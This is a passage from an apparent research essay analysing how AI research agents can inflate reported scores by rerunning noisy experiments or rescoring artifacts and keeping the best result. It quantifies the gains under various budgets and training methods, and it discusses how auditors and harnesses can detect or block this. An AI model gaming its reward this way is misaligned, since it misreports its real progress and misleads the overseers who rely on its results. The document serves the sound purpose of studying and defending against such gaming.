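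A designer can separate the lasting part from the measurement part by copying Jordan's test and scoring every run on two halves of the test set. The covariance of the two scores across runs estimates σ_L². If a language model or a timer does the scoring, scoring one fixed artifact several times also helps, since any variation must then come from the scorer.

Wang also measures the error from the choice of questions, which repeated runs on the same questions don't capture. In comparisons between two models, this error is typically smaller than the noise from generating new answers, and less than half as large on the mathematics benchmark MATH500. Most of the uncertainty in such a comparison therefore comes from noise that rerunning can exploit.

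### Noise levels in 2025 and 2026

Published noise levels range from a fraction of a point to more than ten points. For training, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three seeds of a language model trained from scratch, and the fine-tuning figures come from *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. For agents, *AgentLens* (2026) evaluates one coding agent five times, and *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests eight agents three times each on making programs faster. For judges, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 977 school essays three times each in *LLM Judges as Raters*. The last column below is each σ multiplied by κ₈, assuming normally distributed noise.

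| Repeated experiment | σ, on a scale of 0–100 | Expected gain from the best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 3-billion-parameter model, average over tasks (*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*) | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning, three of the noisier tasks (*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*) | 3.5–4.3 | 5.0–6.1 |
| Coding agents, all 500 tasks (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 0.7–1.8 | 1.0–2.6 |
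| Coding agent, quality index (*AgentLens*) | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| Agents that speed up programs, whole benchmark (*Accelerate Bench*) | 0.6–3.9 | 0.8–5.5 |
| The same agents, a single task (*Accelerate Bench*) | 6.9–13.2 | 9.8–18.8 |
| Judges, one unchanged essay (Sunkavalli) | 4.3 | 6.2 |

The single-task figures are the most relevant to training, because an episode usually covers one task, with no averaging across tasks. On *Accelerate Bench*, eight attempts at one task would add 10 to 19 points to the expected reward. Much of that gain is probably real, since an agent that starts again writes a different program, which may be faster. Even so, a designer who took σ from a published benchmark average would underestimate the reward for retrying by a factor of several.

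Agents' scores vary so much partly because small early differences grow. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, tested five models with ten seeds each on a tool-calling benchmark. Scores on single requests were stable, but scores on longer conversations deviated by up to about 3%.

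Noise of this size makes real gains hard to tell from luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. With σ = 1.5, an agent that ran an unchanged system nine times and kept the best result would report a gain of 2.2 points on average.

Timing can be far noisier than accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast programs and ranked each program's speed against human solutions. When they timed unchanged code on the machines that also ran the training, its percentile rank changed by 41 points on average from one run to the next. After they moved the timing to isolated machines and chose a stable ranking formula, scores changed by about 3 points between repeated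 measurements. Under the first setup, an agent that could rerun its program could score well with very little optimisation.

How consistent a judge's verdicts are depends on the question. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times per question which of two good answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, and on 28% of the questions more than 20% did. By contrast, the judge in *SWE Atlas* (2026) checked answers about code against narrow criteria and gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of 510 items.

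Part of the judges' noise comes from their temperature setting. Sunkavalli's judges graded at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model choose its words partly at random. This randomness accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation in scores, depending on the judge. At temperature zero, one judge always gave the same score. Even with a noisy judge, generating a new answer can change the score more than judging the same answer again. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), it moved scores 1.6 to 3.1 times as much.

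### When runs are not independent or not normal

The gain is σκₙ when runs are independent and their scores are roughly normal. If runs are deterministic, as they nearly were for most programs in Ning and colleagues' study, σ is zero and rerunning doesn't raise the expected reward. Setting an agent's temperature to zero isn't enough to make it deterministic. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at that setting, no lower than at the usual temperatures.

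Correlation between runs reduces the gain. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, part of the noise moves all the scores up or down together and gives the agent nothing to choose between. The gain falls to

$$\sigma\,\kappa_n\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, eight runs add 1.01 points, compared with 1.42 if the runs are independent. Timing runs on a busy machine are probably correlated, because runs made minutes apart share the same load. Estimating σ from runs on different days would then exaggerate what an agent can gain within one episode, so back-to-back test runs are better.

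The normal curve fits some experiments well and others badly. Among Jordan's 60,000 fully trained networks, the best and worst differed by 1.4 points, close to the 1.3 expected from normal scores with the same standard deviation. But Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about a third of their runs collapse. One of their three seeds did, scoring 68.7, while the other two scored near 76. With their σ of 4.4, the formula predicts 80 for the best of eight runs. If they are right about the collapses, the best of eight would stay close to 76, and rerunning would only protect against a failed run. Two or three runs would provide most of that protection. Rare, exceptionally high scores would instead make many reruns worth more than the formula predicts.

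### Small changes and reused test questions

The winner's curse applies in much the same way when an agent makes a small change before each new run. Hu and Tang studied it in self-improvement loops, where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each of 20 generations, the model wrote four new versions and scored them on a fixed set of test items. In the basic loop, it adopted the best version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang measured the real accuracy on 600 other items that were not used for selection.

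In their model, the measured gain of candidate k is

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

where Δₖ is its true gain, c is an error that all candidates share, and ηₖ is its own error. The shared error arises because all candidates compete with the same current version on the same items, and it has no influence on which candidate looks best. If true gains differ between candidates with standard deviation s, and their own errors have standard deviation e, the best-looking of K candidates overstates its gain on average by

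$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

This is the earlier split into a lasting part and a measurement part, with s replacing σ_L and e replacing σ_M. Rerunning until lucky is the case s = 0, where the candidates are equally good and the top scorer's lead is entirely measurement error. The average shared error is zero if each generation uses new test items, but may not be if the loop reuses them.

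Unlike exact repeats, small changes also let the agent exploit the choice of test questions. Rewording an instruction changes some of the answers, and on a small test set a few lucky changes are enough to raise the score. With 16 items, the resulting error in the score has a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 11 points at the rates of change Hu and Tang observed.

Their preplanned main study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight repetitions each. The basic loops' final scores exceeded real accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On a task of sorting bank customers' messages, the scores of loops with 16 items rose 12.5 points while real accuracy fell 0.6 points. Larger test sets also led to better instructions on a question-sorting task, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but not on school mathematics.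 None of these loops involved reinforcement learning or research agents, so the effect sizes may not carry over to those settings, although the mechanism requires only noisy scores and a choice of the best.

Stricter rules for adopting a new version did not help over whole runs. With 16 items, a significance test rejected almost every change and missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on the question-sorting task. A rule that picked the winner on half of the items and required it to win again on the other half ended 1.6 points below the basic loop on average. A rule that used pilot runs to estimate how often changes help ended 2.1 points below it, though neither difference was statistically clear. The calibrated rules did improve single decisions on fresh items, mainly by adopting fewer changes. Hu and Tang suggest that in a long loop the current version's lucky score may already make it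 harder for later candidates to win, but they did not establish this.

A small independent check worked better for reporting. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item loop uses on its candidates, and removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but that is nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2, so the check is a poor measure of any one loop's gain. It would be more useful as a training reward, because chance errors, unlike a bias, largely cancel over many episodes.

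## Compute budgets and the choice between a rerun and a new idea

An agent that keeps its best score always gains by running again if runs are unlimited and carry no penalty. Real runs use compute, and a training set-up can reflect this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each run, or by setting a fixed budget with no penalty for runs within it. With a penalty, a rerun has to raise the reward by more than the penalty to be worthwhile. With a fixed budget, it has to be worth more than the new idea the agent could have tried instead, so the choice depends on how good the agent's remaining ideas are.

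### A price for every run

Suppose the reward is the best score minus a price c for each run. The agent has already run the 70-point method, and its best score so far lies u standard deviations above 70. Another run returns 70 + σZ, which raises the best score only if Z is greater than u. On average, it raises the best score by

$$\sigma\int_u^\infty (z-u)\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \sigma\left[\varphi(u)-u\,(1-\Phi(u))\right]$$

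With σ = 1, this expected improvement is 0.40 points if the best score is 70, 0.08 points if it is 71, and 0.008 points if it is 72. The agent should run again as long as the expected improvement exceeds c.

The rule needs to look only one run ahead. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) describes a searcher facing closed boxes, each with a random reward and a fee for opening it. The searcher keeps only the best reward found. Each box has a reservation price, which is the reward in hand at which the expected gain from opening that box equals its fee. The best plan is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation prices of all the closed boxes.

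Reruns of one method are identical boxes, so they share a single reservation price. For an agent this is the *stopping score*, the score at which a further run is no longer worth its cost. It lies u* standard deviations above the mean, where

$$\varphi(u^*)-u^*\,(1-\Phi(u^*)) = \frac{c}{\sigma}$$

Each run reaches the stopping score with probability 1 − Φ(u*), so the agent makes 1/(1 − Φ(u*)) runs on average.

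| Price per run | Stopping score (μ = 70, σ = 1) | Chance of a second run | Average number of runs | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | 71.94 | 97% | 38 | 72.32 |
| 0.05σ | 71.26 | 90% | 10 | 71.73 |
| 0.2σ | 70.49 | 69% | 3.2 | 71.14 |
| 0.4σ | 70.00 | 50% | 2.0 | 70.80 |
| 1σ | 69.10 | 18% | 1.2 | 70.33 |

A penalty on each run reduces reruns but doesn't eliminate them, because a second run is still worthwhile after a bad first score. If the first run returns 68, a second improves the best score by 2.0 points on average, twice the highest penalty in the table. Keeping second runs below 5% of episodes would require a penalty of about 1.7σ. The agent would then stop testing any new idea with an expected improvement of less than 1.7 points, and honest replication would incur the same penalty.

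The agent also gains more from its runs than an agent that makes a fixed number. With a penalty of 0.2σ per run, it makes 3.2 runs on average and reaches an average best score of 71.14, whereas an agent that always makes four runs averages 71.03. It does better because it stops after early luck and makes more runs in episodes that begin badly. An auditor who estimates the inflation by putting the average number of runs into κₙ will therefore underestimate it.

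The number of reruns depends on the penalty per run relative to the noise, so the same penalty has very different effects on different tasks. A penalty of 0.2 points leads to an average of 1.2 runs if σ is 0.2 points, 3.2 if σ is 1 point, and about ten if σ is 4 points, as in some of the noisier fine-tuning tasks. To limit reruns equally across tasks, a designer has to measure σ for each one and set the penalty in proportion to it.

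If the reward is a bonus for reaching a pass mark, a fixed penalty per run either leaves the agent rerunning until it passes or stops it from rerunning at all. This is because a rerun that passes with probability p is worth p times the bonus, however many runs have already failed. Suppose the bonus is 1 point and the mark is 71, which the 70-point method reaches 16% of the time. With a penalty of 0.15 points per run, the agent keeps running until it passes, which takes 6.3 runs on average. With a penalty of 0.17 points, it doesn't rerun, because even one rerun would lose points on average.

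### A fixed budget without a price

Many set-ups give agents a fixed budget and don't penalize them for using it. For example, Zhou and colleagues' agents have 20 turns and get no reward for unused ones. The only drawback of a rerun is then that the agent can't use that turn for something else.

Suppose the best score is 71.5, which is 1.5σ above the mean of the current method. A rerun raises it by 0.029 points on average. To value a new idea, suppose that the true scores of the agent's ideas are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ. The first score of a new idea then varies for two reasons, its unknown quality and the run-to-run noise, and its expected improvement over a best score b is

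$$s\left[\varphi(v)-v\,(1-\Phi(v))\right],\qquad s=\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2},\qquad v=\frac{b-m}{s}$$

| Next run | Share of ideas truly better than the current method | Expected improvement on 71.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the 70-point method | – | 0.029 |
| New idea, m = 70, τ = 1 | 50% | 0.105 |
| New idea, m = 69, τ = 1 | 16% | 0.022 |
| New idea, m = 68, τ = 1 | 2% | 0.003 |
| New idea, m = 68, τ = 3 | 25% | 0.214 |

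If new ideas are on average as good as the current method, trying one is worth more than three times as much as a rerun. If they are on average 2 points worse, with a standard deviation (τ) of 1 point, a rerun is worth about ten times as much as a new idea. At the same τ, the two are worth the same when ideas average 0.83 points below the current method, in which case about 20% of ideas are truly better.

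The ideas in the last row have the same low average but a wider spread, and each is worth seven times as much as a rerun. A failed idea uses up only one run, however badly it fails. Weitzman gives the example of a research department that can develop two technologies. One would save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The other has a one in five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The first is cheaper and faster to develop and has the higher expected saving, but the best plan starts with the second because a success there would end the search. Trying bold ideas can therefore be a better way to get high scores than rerunning with new seeds.

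Rerunning also becomes less attractive relative to trying a new idea as lucky reruns raise the best score. With a best score of 70, a rerun is the better choice unless at least 36% of ideas are truly better (again with τ = 1). With a best score of 72.5, that threshold falls to 12%.

These figures are for the last run of a budget. With more runs left, a new idea has a further advantage, because the agent can rerun it if it looks promising. With two runs left and a best score of 71.5, the break-even point moves from 0.83 points below the current method to nearly 1 point below. An agent that uses its budget well would therefore tend to explore first and rerun at the end, so an auditor should look for reruns there.

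*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) applies Weitzman's rule to the tuning of expensive experiments, and proves that a limit on average spending has an equivalent price, meaning that charging some factor λ times each run's cost leads to the best policy. In the running example, an average budget of ten reruns corresponds to a price of about 0.05σ. Under a strict cap of ten runs per episode, by contrast, an agent with nothing else to try uses all ten even after an early success. Its average best score is 71.54, compared with 71.73 for an agent that can move unused runs from lucky episodes to unlucky ones.

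### How good ideas are late in a search

The better choice depends on the share of new ideas that are real improvements. Hu and Tang measured this share in some of their loops by scoring every rewritten instruction on the held-out items. On the question-sorting task, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction improved on it. Of later rewrites, 4% to 39% improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. The median over their twelve settings was 20%, which is also the break-even share in the example above.

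The decline continued as the loops went on. In one set of runs, 32% of first-generation candidates were better by more than 1.8 points, roughly the standard error of the measurement, compared with 2.3% in generations 11 to 20. Using a larger model to write the instructions hardly helped. For the smallest model on question sorting, later rewrites were on average 13.5 points worse than the current version, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points between candidates. The average rewrite was therefore almost two standard deviations below the current version, close to the case in which a rerun beats a new idea by a factor of ten.

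Hu and Tang's loops could not gain from a rerun, because the software scored each instruction once per item and reused the stored result. Their candidates were also rewritten instructions, whereas a research agent that can change the code has more to try. But the better a method already is, the more likely a change is to damage it, while the value of a rerun depends only on the noise and on how lucky the best score already is. Reruns should therefore become more attractive relative to changes late in a search.

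An experiment with a research agent shows a similar decline. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed an image classifier over ten weeks. It ran about a hundred experiments, one at a time, and kept a change only if the score beat the previous best. The table covers the first phase, which used CIFAR-10 images. Its last column multiplies the success rate by the average gain.

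| Experiments | Successes | Average gain per success (points) | Average gain per experiment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 | 3.8 |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 | 0.035 |

Suppose the run-to-run noise was 0.15 points, as it was for Jordan's fully trained networks on the same pictures. If the best score so far was average for its design, rerunning that design would have raised the best score by 0.06 points on average, more than a typical late experiment did. If the score was already one standard deviation above that average, a rerun would have added only 0.012 points, and new ideas would still have been the better choice. The noise level is a guess, because the networks differ. If it is roughly right, some of the six late successes were probably luck, since their average gain was little more than one standard deviation.

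The agent did not take this route, and it never proposed a test with several seeds, although its instructions listed such tests as one possible direction. However, nobody was training it on its scores, and a lucky new seed would have counted as an improvement under the rule for keeping changes.

Better ideas can also reduce the appeal of reruns. After the 42nd experiment, Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent access to research literature and let it make more changes to the code. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the average gain per experiment roughly doubled to 0.07 points. Several things changed at once, so it isn't clear which helped. The agent later ran out of useful changes again on the much larger ImageNet dataset, where only 2 of 18 experiments succeeded.

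In Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" project, a coding agent repeatedly modifies the training of a small language model. According to OODA Loop, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days, and 20 of them, about 3%, produced improvements. A commenter on Hacker News noticed that the last improvement in the project's plot came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137, which amounts to a rerun. Another commenter, on GitHub, quoted a later report from the project in which seed 137 did not help. This is what we would expect if the earlier improvement was luck, but a discussion thread is weak evidence.

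### Budgets left unspent

Once an agent has no promising ideas left, it has no other use for the rest of a fixed budget, so even a tiny expected improvement makes a rerun worthwhile. Suppose the agent has used 8 of its 20 turns, its best score is 71.5, and it has run out of ideas. Submitting now earns 71.5, while spending the other 12 turns on reruns raises the expected reward by 0.29 points, with a 56% chance of any improvement. A large budget that agents rarely use up therefore leaves many turns for reruns.

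Current agents often stop early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that settle on the first defensible mechanism and write their report after one shallow pass. Its remedy is an external loop that can prevent the agent from finishing. In one case, the loop blocked the agent from stopping at a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline. Such a loop can produce better research, but it also leaves the agent with runs to spare and few ideas, which is when reruns are most tempting. If the reward counted only the best score, an agent could satisfy a demand for more work by running the same code again.

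The agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun project also left compute unused. In its first session, Claude Code spent about 22 hours idle after stopping on its own, despite instructions to continue. One of these stops came less than half an hour after it had dismissed trying a new seed as a lottery, and it then waited two and a half hours for a user to restart it. Not trying new seeds was reasonable under a rule that judged the mean of all runs. If the reward were for the best single run, the agent could have tried more seeds on the idle compute without displacing other experiments, and training would probably teach an agent to do so.

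Spending spare runs on repeats can also be good practice. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) covers 153 attempts at the same speedrun by 18 models. A record claim required eight runs on fixed seeds, judged by their mean. The stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds instead of one, and ran all eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after a single seed. Repeats are most informative when a decision is close, including when the result so far looks slightly bad. An agent rerunning until lucky has no reason to repeat a method it expects to lose.

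### When a repeat costs less than a new experiment

Runs often need different amounts of compute. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) generalises the stopping rule to such cases. The search should end when no option's expected improvement is large enough to justify the compute needed to evaluate that option.

Scoring a trained model usually takes far less compute than training it. Suppose training and scoring each contribute 0.7 points of noise, and a full run uses compute worth 0.2 points, of which scoring accounts for 0.01. If the agent can only repeat full runs, it makes about three on average. If it can score one trained model repeatedly and keep the best result, it scores the model 28 times on average, and the reported score ends up 1.5 points above the true score even though the model hasn't changed. When scoring takes little compute, the agent therefore shifts towards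 rescoring, the least useful kind of repetition. A harness can prevent this by storing the first score of each artifact and returning it whenever the agent asks again, much as Hu and Tang's software did.

Testing a new idea also takes longer than a rerun because it requires new code. In Ning and colleagues' study, generating and checking a new program took 35 seconds in one setting and 46 in the other, while running a program with one more seed took 14 and 12 seconds. One new program, including its first run, took as long as 3.6 or 4.7 reruns. In the running example, with a best score of 71.5 and ideas as good as the current method, a new idea is worth 0.105 points. Three reruns are worth 0.085 points, four are worth 0.111 and five are worth 0.136. Once the extra time is counted, the advantage of new ideas disappears or becomes a small disadvantage.

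That calculation holds only if a new seed changes the score, and for most of Ning and colleagues' programs it did not. Training on their tasks also took seconds. When training takes hours, writing the code uses a small share of the compute, and testing a new idea uses little more than a rerun.

Ning and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget in order to estimate an idea's quality as precisely as possible. If writing a program costs c_M, running it with one seed costs c_R, and the standard deviations between programs and between seeds are σ_M and σ_R, the best number of seeds per program is

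$$K^*=\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_M}\sqrt{\frac{c_M}{c_R}}$$

Because the number of seeds must be whole, a second seed in the first setting would have been worthwhile only if writing a program took at least 13 times as long as running it. In the second setting, the threshold was 9.5 times. The actual ratios were 2.6 and 3.7, so an honest agent should have used one seed per program and spent the rest of its budget on new implementations. An auditor can use this formula to check an agent's explanation for its reruns. If the agent ran ten seeds of one program when the formula gives one, the need to estimate the idea's quality does not convincingly explain the extra runs.

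### Parallel runs

In Weitzman's model, the agent opens one box at a time, which leaves out parallel search. An agent that launches several reruns at once has to choose their number before it sees any score. It should add runs as long as the next one increases κₙ by more than c/σ. At c = 0.05σ this gives ten runs, about the same as the average for one-at-a-time reruns, but the average best score is 71.54 instead of 71.73. At c = 0.2σ it gives three runs, with an average best score of 70.85 instead of 71.14. Parallel launching therefore leaves the number of reruns much the same but lowers their net gain, because the agent can't stop early if its first score is excellent.

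This changes if the budget counts wall-clock hours instead of runs. Suppose the agent can train eight models in parallel and has five ideas to test. It can use the other three places to rerun the current best method without displacing any of the ideas. If the best score is 71.5 and none of the ideas beats it, the three reruns would raise it by 0.085 points on average. If the budget counts GPU-hours, the reruns use hours that could go to later experiments, provided the agent can save them.

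## Episode length and the time a run takes

Time can limit reruns even when using compute carries no penalty, because every episode has to end and some training methods give slow episodes less credit or leave more of them out of the updates. The papers on these methods study efficiency in general, so the effects on rerunning are inferences from the formulas, not experimental findings.

### Runs that fit into an episode

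A 48-hour episode fits 96 half-hour runs done one after another. The best of 96 is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean (κₙ), so the 70-point method would get a reported score of about 72.5. An 8-hour episode fits four two-hour runs, with an expected best of 71.0. That is two-fifths of the gain from one twenty-fourth as many runs, because each extra run adds less than the one before. Both figures are upper limits, since writing code and testing other ideas also take time.

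A cap this tight also rules out honest replication. Detecting a one-point improvement requires 21 runs of each method, which would take 84 hours in total at two hours per run.

The agent can partly get around a cap on hours by choosing quick experiments. Suppose it has 8 hours and two methods, a slower one with a true score of 70 that takes two hours per run, and a quicker one with a true score of 69.5 that takes 20 minutes. If the agent fills the time with reruns and keeps the highest score, the slower method reaches 71.0 after four runs and the quicker one 71.4 after 24. Quick training is often noisier too, as in Jordan's experiments, which would widen the gap. A cap on the number of runs or turns doesn't create this preference for quick methods.

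### Discounting

Reinforcement learning can make a reward count for less the later it arrives. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward R at the end of an episode of T steps counts for the action at step t as

$$\gamma^{\,T-t}R$$

With γ = 0.999, ten more steps multiply the reward by 0.990. If a rerun takes ten steps, the delay therefore reduces a score of 70 by 1%, or 0.70 points. A second run adds only 0.56 points on average, so an agent that always ran its experiment twice would get less discounted reward on average than one that ran it once. With γ = 1, the delay doesn't reduce the reward.

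An agent that sees its first score can be more selective. If its best score so far is b and a rerun takes k steps, the rerun pays if

$$\sigma\left[\varphi(u)-u\,(1-\Phi(u))\right] > (\gamma^{-k}-1)\,b,\qquad u=\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The left side is the expected improvement from the stopping rule, and the right side takes the place of the price per run.

| Discount per step | Steps per rerun | Cost of the delay on 70 points | A rerun pays if the best score is below |
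|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any number | 0 | No limit |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.07 | 71.1 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.70 | 69.5 |
| 0.995 | 1 | 0.35 | 70.1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 3.50 | 66.5 |

With γ = 0.999 and ten steps per rerun, a second run is still worthwhile when the first score is below 69.5, which happens in 31% of episodes.

Discounting is a poor substitute for a penalty on each run, because the amount it deducts for delay depends on where the score's zero is. If the reward were the number of points above a 60-point baseline, a first score of 70 would be worth 10, ten steps of delay would reduce that by 0.10, and a second run would easily be worth the delay. If rewards are negative, delay increases the return. A log loss of 0.50 (lower is better) becomes a reward of −0.50 when the designer flips its sign, and ten steps later it counts as −0.495. With a bonus for reaching a pass mark, the agent has no reward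 to lose until it passes, so discounting alone never gives it a reason to stop trying.

The discount also applies per step rather than per hour. If the agent starts a training run with one command, the reward is discounted by the same amount whether the run takes two hours or 90 seconds.

Most language-model agents train without a discount. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives γ = 1 as the common setting, because episodes have a finite length. GRPO, a popular method, samples several episodes of one task and compares their rewards. According to *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), when GRPO is applied to episodes with many turns, it treats the whole interaction as a single action, which fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly. Its users tune the maximum number of turns instead. Yang and colleagues used a different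 algorithm but also set γ to 1, as did Tian and Yang.

One exception is *IterResearch* (2025), which describes an agent for long research questions trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.995, partly to discourage repeated searches for similar information. The discount shortened its episodes by 5.7% on average. For an agent that runs experiments, the same value would make a one-step rerun worthwhile only if the first score was below about 70.1.

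A lower γ makes agents quicker. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller", lower values reduced the number of turns towards the roughly 5.6 that the best strategy needs. On harder tasks, a lower γ can also make agents succeed less often. In *ProCredit* (2026), Ma, Zhu and colleagues trained agents to carry out errands across several apps and compared γ = 0.95 with γ = 1. Without the discount, the share of completed tasks was about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points higher for models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. With the discount, the two smaller models learned to work in fewer turns, and most of the drop in completed tasks was on medium and hard ones. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports milder effects for single answers. Discounted models gave shorter responses and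 on average matched the accuracy of undiscounted ones, though too strong a discount could reduce accuracy.

A designer who follows these results will probably choose γ = 1 for long research tasks. The agent then loses no reward by delaying, so only the length of the episode limits its reruns.

### Updates from whatever has finished

Experiments differ greatly in length, so a trainer that waits for the slowest one leaves much of its hardware idle. Many systems therefore update the policy while some episodes are still running, which can give short episodes too much influence.

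Yang and colleagues derive the size of this bias as follows. If the policy chooses action x with probability π(x|s) and the action takes time Δtₓ, a training period of length T yields about

$$n_x\approx\frac{\pi(x\mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

samples of it. Each sample contributes the gradient of log π(x|s) times the advantage, so the total contribution is

$$G_x\approx\frac{\pi(x\mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid s)\,\hat A_x$$

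An action that takes twice as long has half the influence on the updates. Multiplying each sample's contribution by its duration, Δtₓ, corrects for this. In practice, Yang and colleagues divide the durations by the batch average to keep the updates from becoming too large.

Without this correction, the agent soon settled on very fast programs. When predicting which online requests for a free pizza succeed, it converged on a simple linear model that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64. With the correction, it explored slower methods such as gradient boosting, and one of its later programs scored 0.66 after running for 115 seconds.

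Whether the bias arises depends on how the trainer collects episodes. The formula holds if each kind of action receives a share of the *running time* equal to its probability. In many systems, however, each worker draws an action from the policy, finishes it, returns the result and draws the next. Slow episodes then arrive late, but over a long period the counts match the policy's probabilities. The bias lasts only if the trainer drops slow episodes or cuts them off.

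Yang and colleagues' algorithm leaves some slow programs out of its updates. It launches m times as many programs as it needs for a batch and updates the policy as soon as the first full batch has finished. Suppose m = 2, half of the programs train one model, and the other half train two and keep the better. If all training runs are equally long, the batch consists entirely of single-run programs. Weighting samples by duration can't correct this, because the batch contains no slow samples.

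Systems that keep the slow episodes still favour short ones, but only temporarily. According to MiniMax's *Forge*, which describes the company's training framework, taking episodes in order of completion fills early training with short, easy tasks and later training with clusters of hard ones. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) places the bias at the start of training, when only short episodes have had time to finish. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) also mentions a possible bias towards shorter, easier examples.

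The bias discourages rerunning, but not reliably. For example, suppose 100 launched episodes use one run and earn 70 points each, while another 100 use two runs, earn 70.56 points each and take twice as long. If one episode in seven fails and scores 0, the usual reward is 60. The table shows the total push towards each behaviour, which is the number of episodes that reach the trainer multiplied by their weight and their advantage.

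| Collection and weighting | Push towards one run | Push towards two runs |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes kept, equal weights | 1,000 | 1,056 |
| Number in inverse proportion to duration, equal weights | 1,000 | 528 |
| Number in inverse proportion to duration, weighted by duration | 1,000 | 1,056 |
| All episodes kept, weighted by duration | 1,000 | 2,112 |

In the second row, training favours the single run, although two runs earn more. The duration-aware correction in the third row restores the second run's advantage, so training no longer discourages rerunning. If the trainer never dropped slow episodes, as in the last row, the same correction gives reruns twice the influence they should have.

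The brake depends on a low baseline. If the usual reward is 70, the single run has an advantage of zero and the second run still gains, though more slowly. With these numbers, the bias favours single runs only while the baseline is below 69.4, which is most likely early in training, when many programs crash. The brake would therefore weaken as the agent becomes competent and starts to run out of good ideas.

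The other remedies for the bias probably also remove its check on rerunning. MiniMax restricts the trainer to a window at the front of the queue, for example 30% of the episodes under way, and makes it wait for slow episodes in that window. *Solar Open 2* starts with a stock of finished episodes and draws each batch from all length groups. Neither remedy distinguishes an episode that is long because the task is hard from one that is long because the agent kept rerunning experiments.

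In Yang and colleagues' system, the argument applies only to programs that loop over several seeds. Average execution time still tended to fall after the correction. Time limits are one possible reason, because a program that trains ten models is more likely to exceed its limit than a program that trains one.

### Charging for time at the going rate

The duration-aware correction stops training from penalising slow actions by accident. Tian and Yang penalise them on purpose. Their reward-rate policy gradient aims for the highest reward per unit of time over the long run, and replaces the reward r of an action that takes time δ with

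$$\tilde r = r-\rho\,\delta$$

Here ρ is the reward per second that the agent could earn by using its time well. An action has a positive relative reward only if it earns more than ρ times the number of seconds it takes.

The best possible rate is unknown at the start, so the method estimates ρ during training. The agent writes a program, and the system stores its score and running time. The system then fits a probability distribution to the rewards and times of recent attempts, simulates 1,000 batches from it, and takes the 95th percentile of their rates as ρ. It uses ρ to penalize each program for its running time, then updates the policy. For a simplified problem, Tian and Yang prove that repeating these steps leads to the best rate if each estimate is accurate.

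If failed programs received a reward of 0, one that crashed on its first line would incur almost no time penalty and could score higher than a genuine attempt at the task. The system therefore gives every failure a reward of −10 and counts it as having run for the full time limit, usually 600 seconds.

Tian and Yang compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model, giving both the same time budget. On 22 tasks from MLE-bench, the method's average score was 19.2% better, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. In one task, identifying who wrote horror stories, the method's example program reached a log loss of 0.469 in 5 seconds, while the one from ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.727 in 13 seconds. On the NanoGPT speedrun, the method's margin below the target loss of 3.28 was 85.7% larger.

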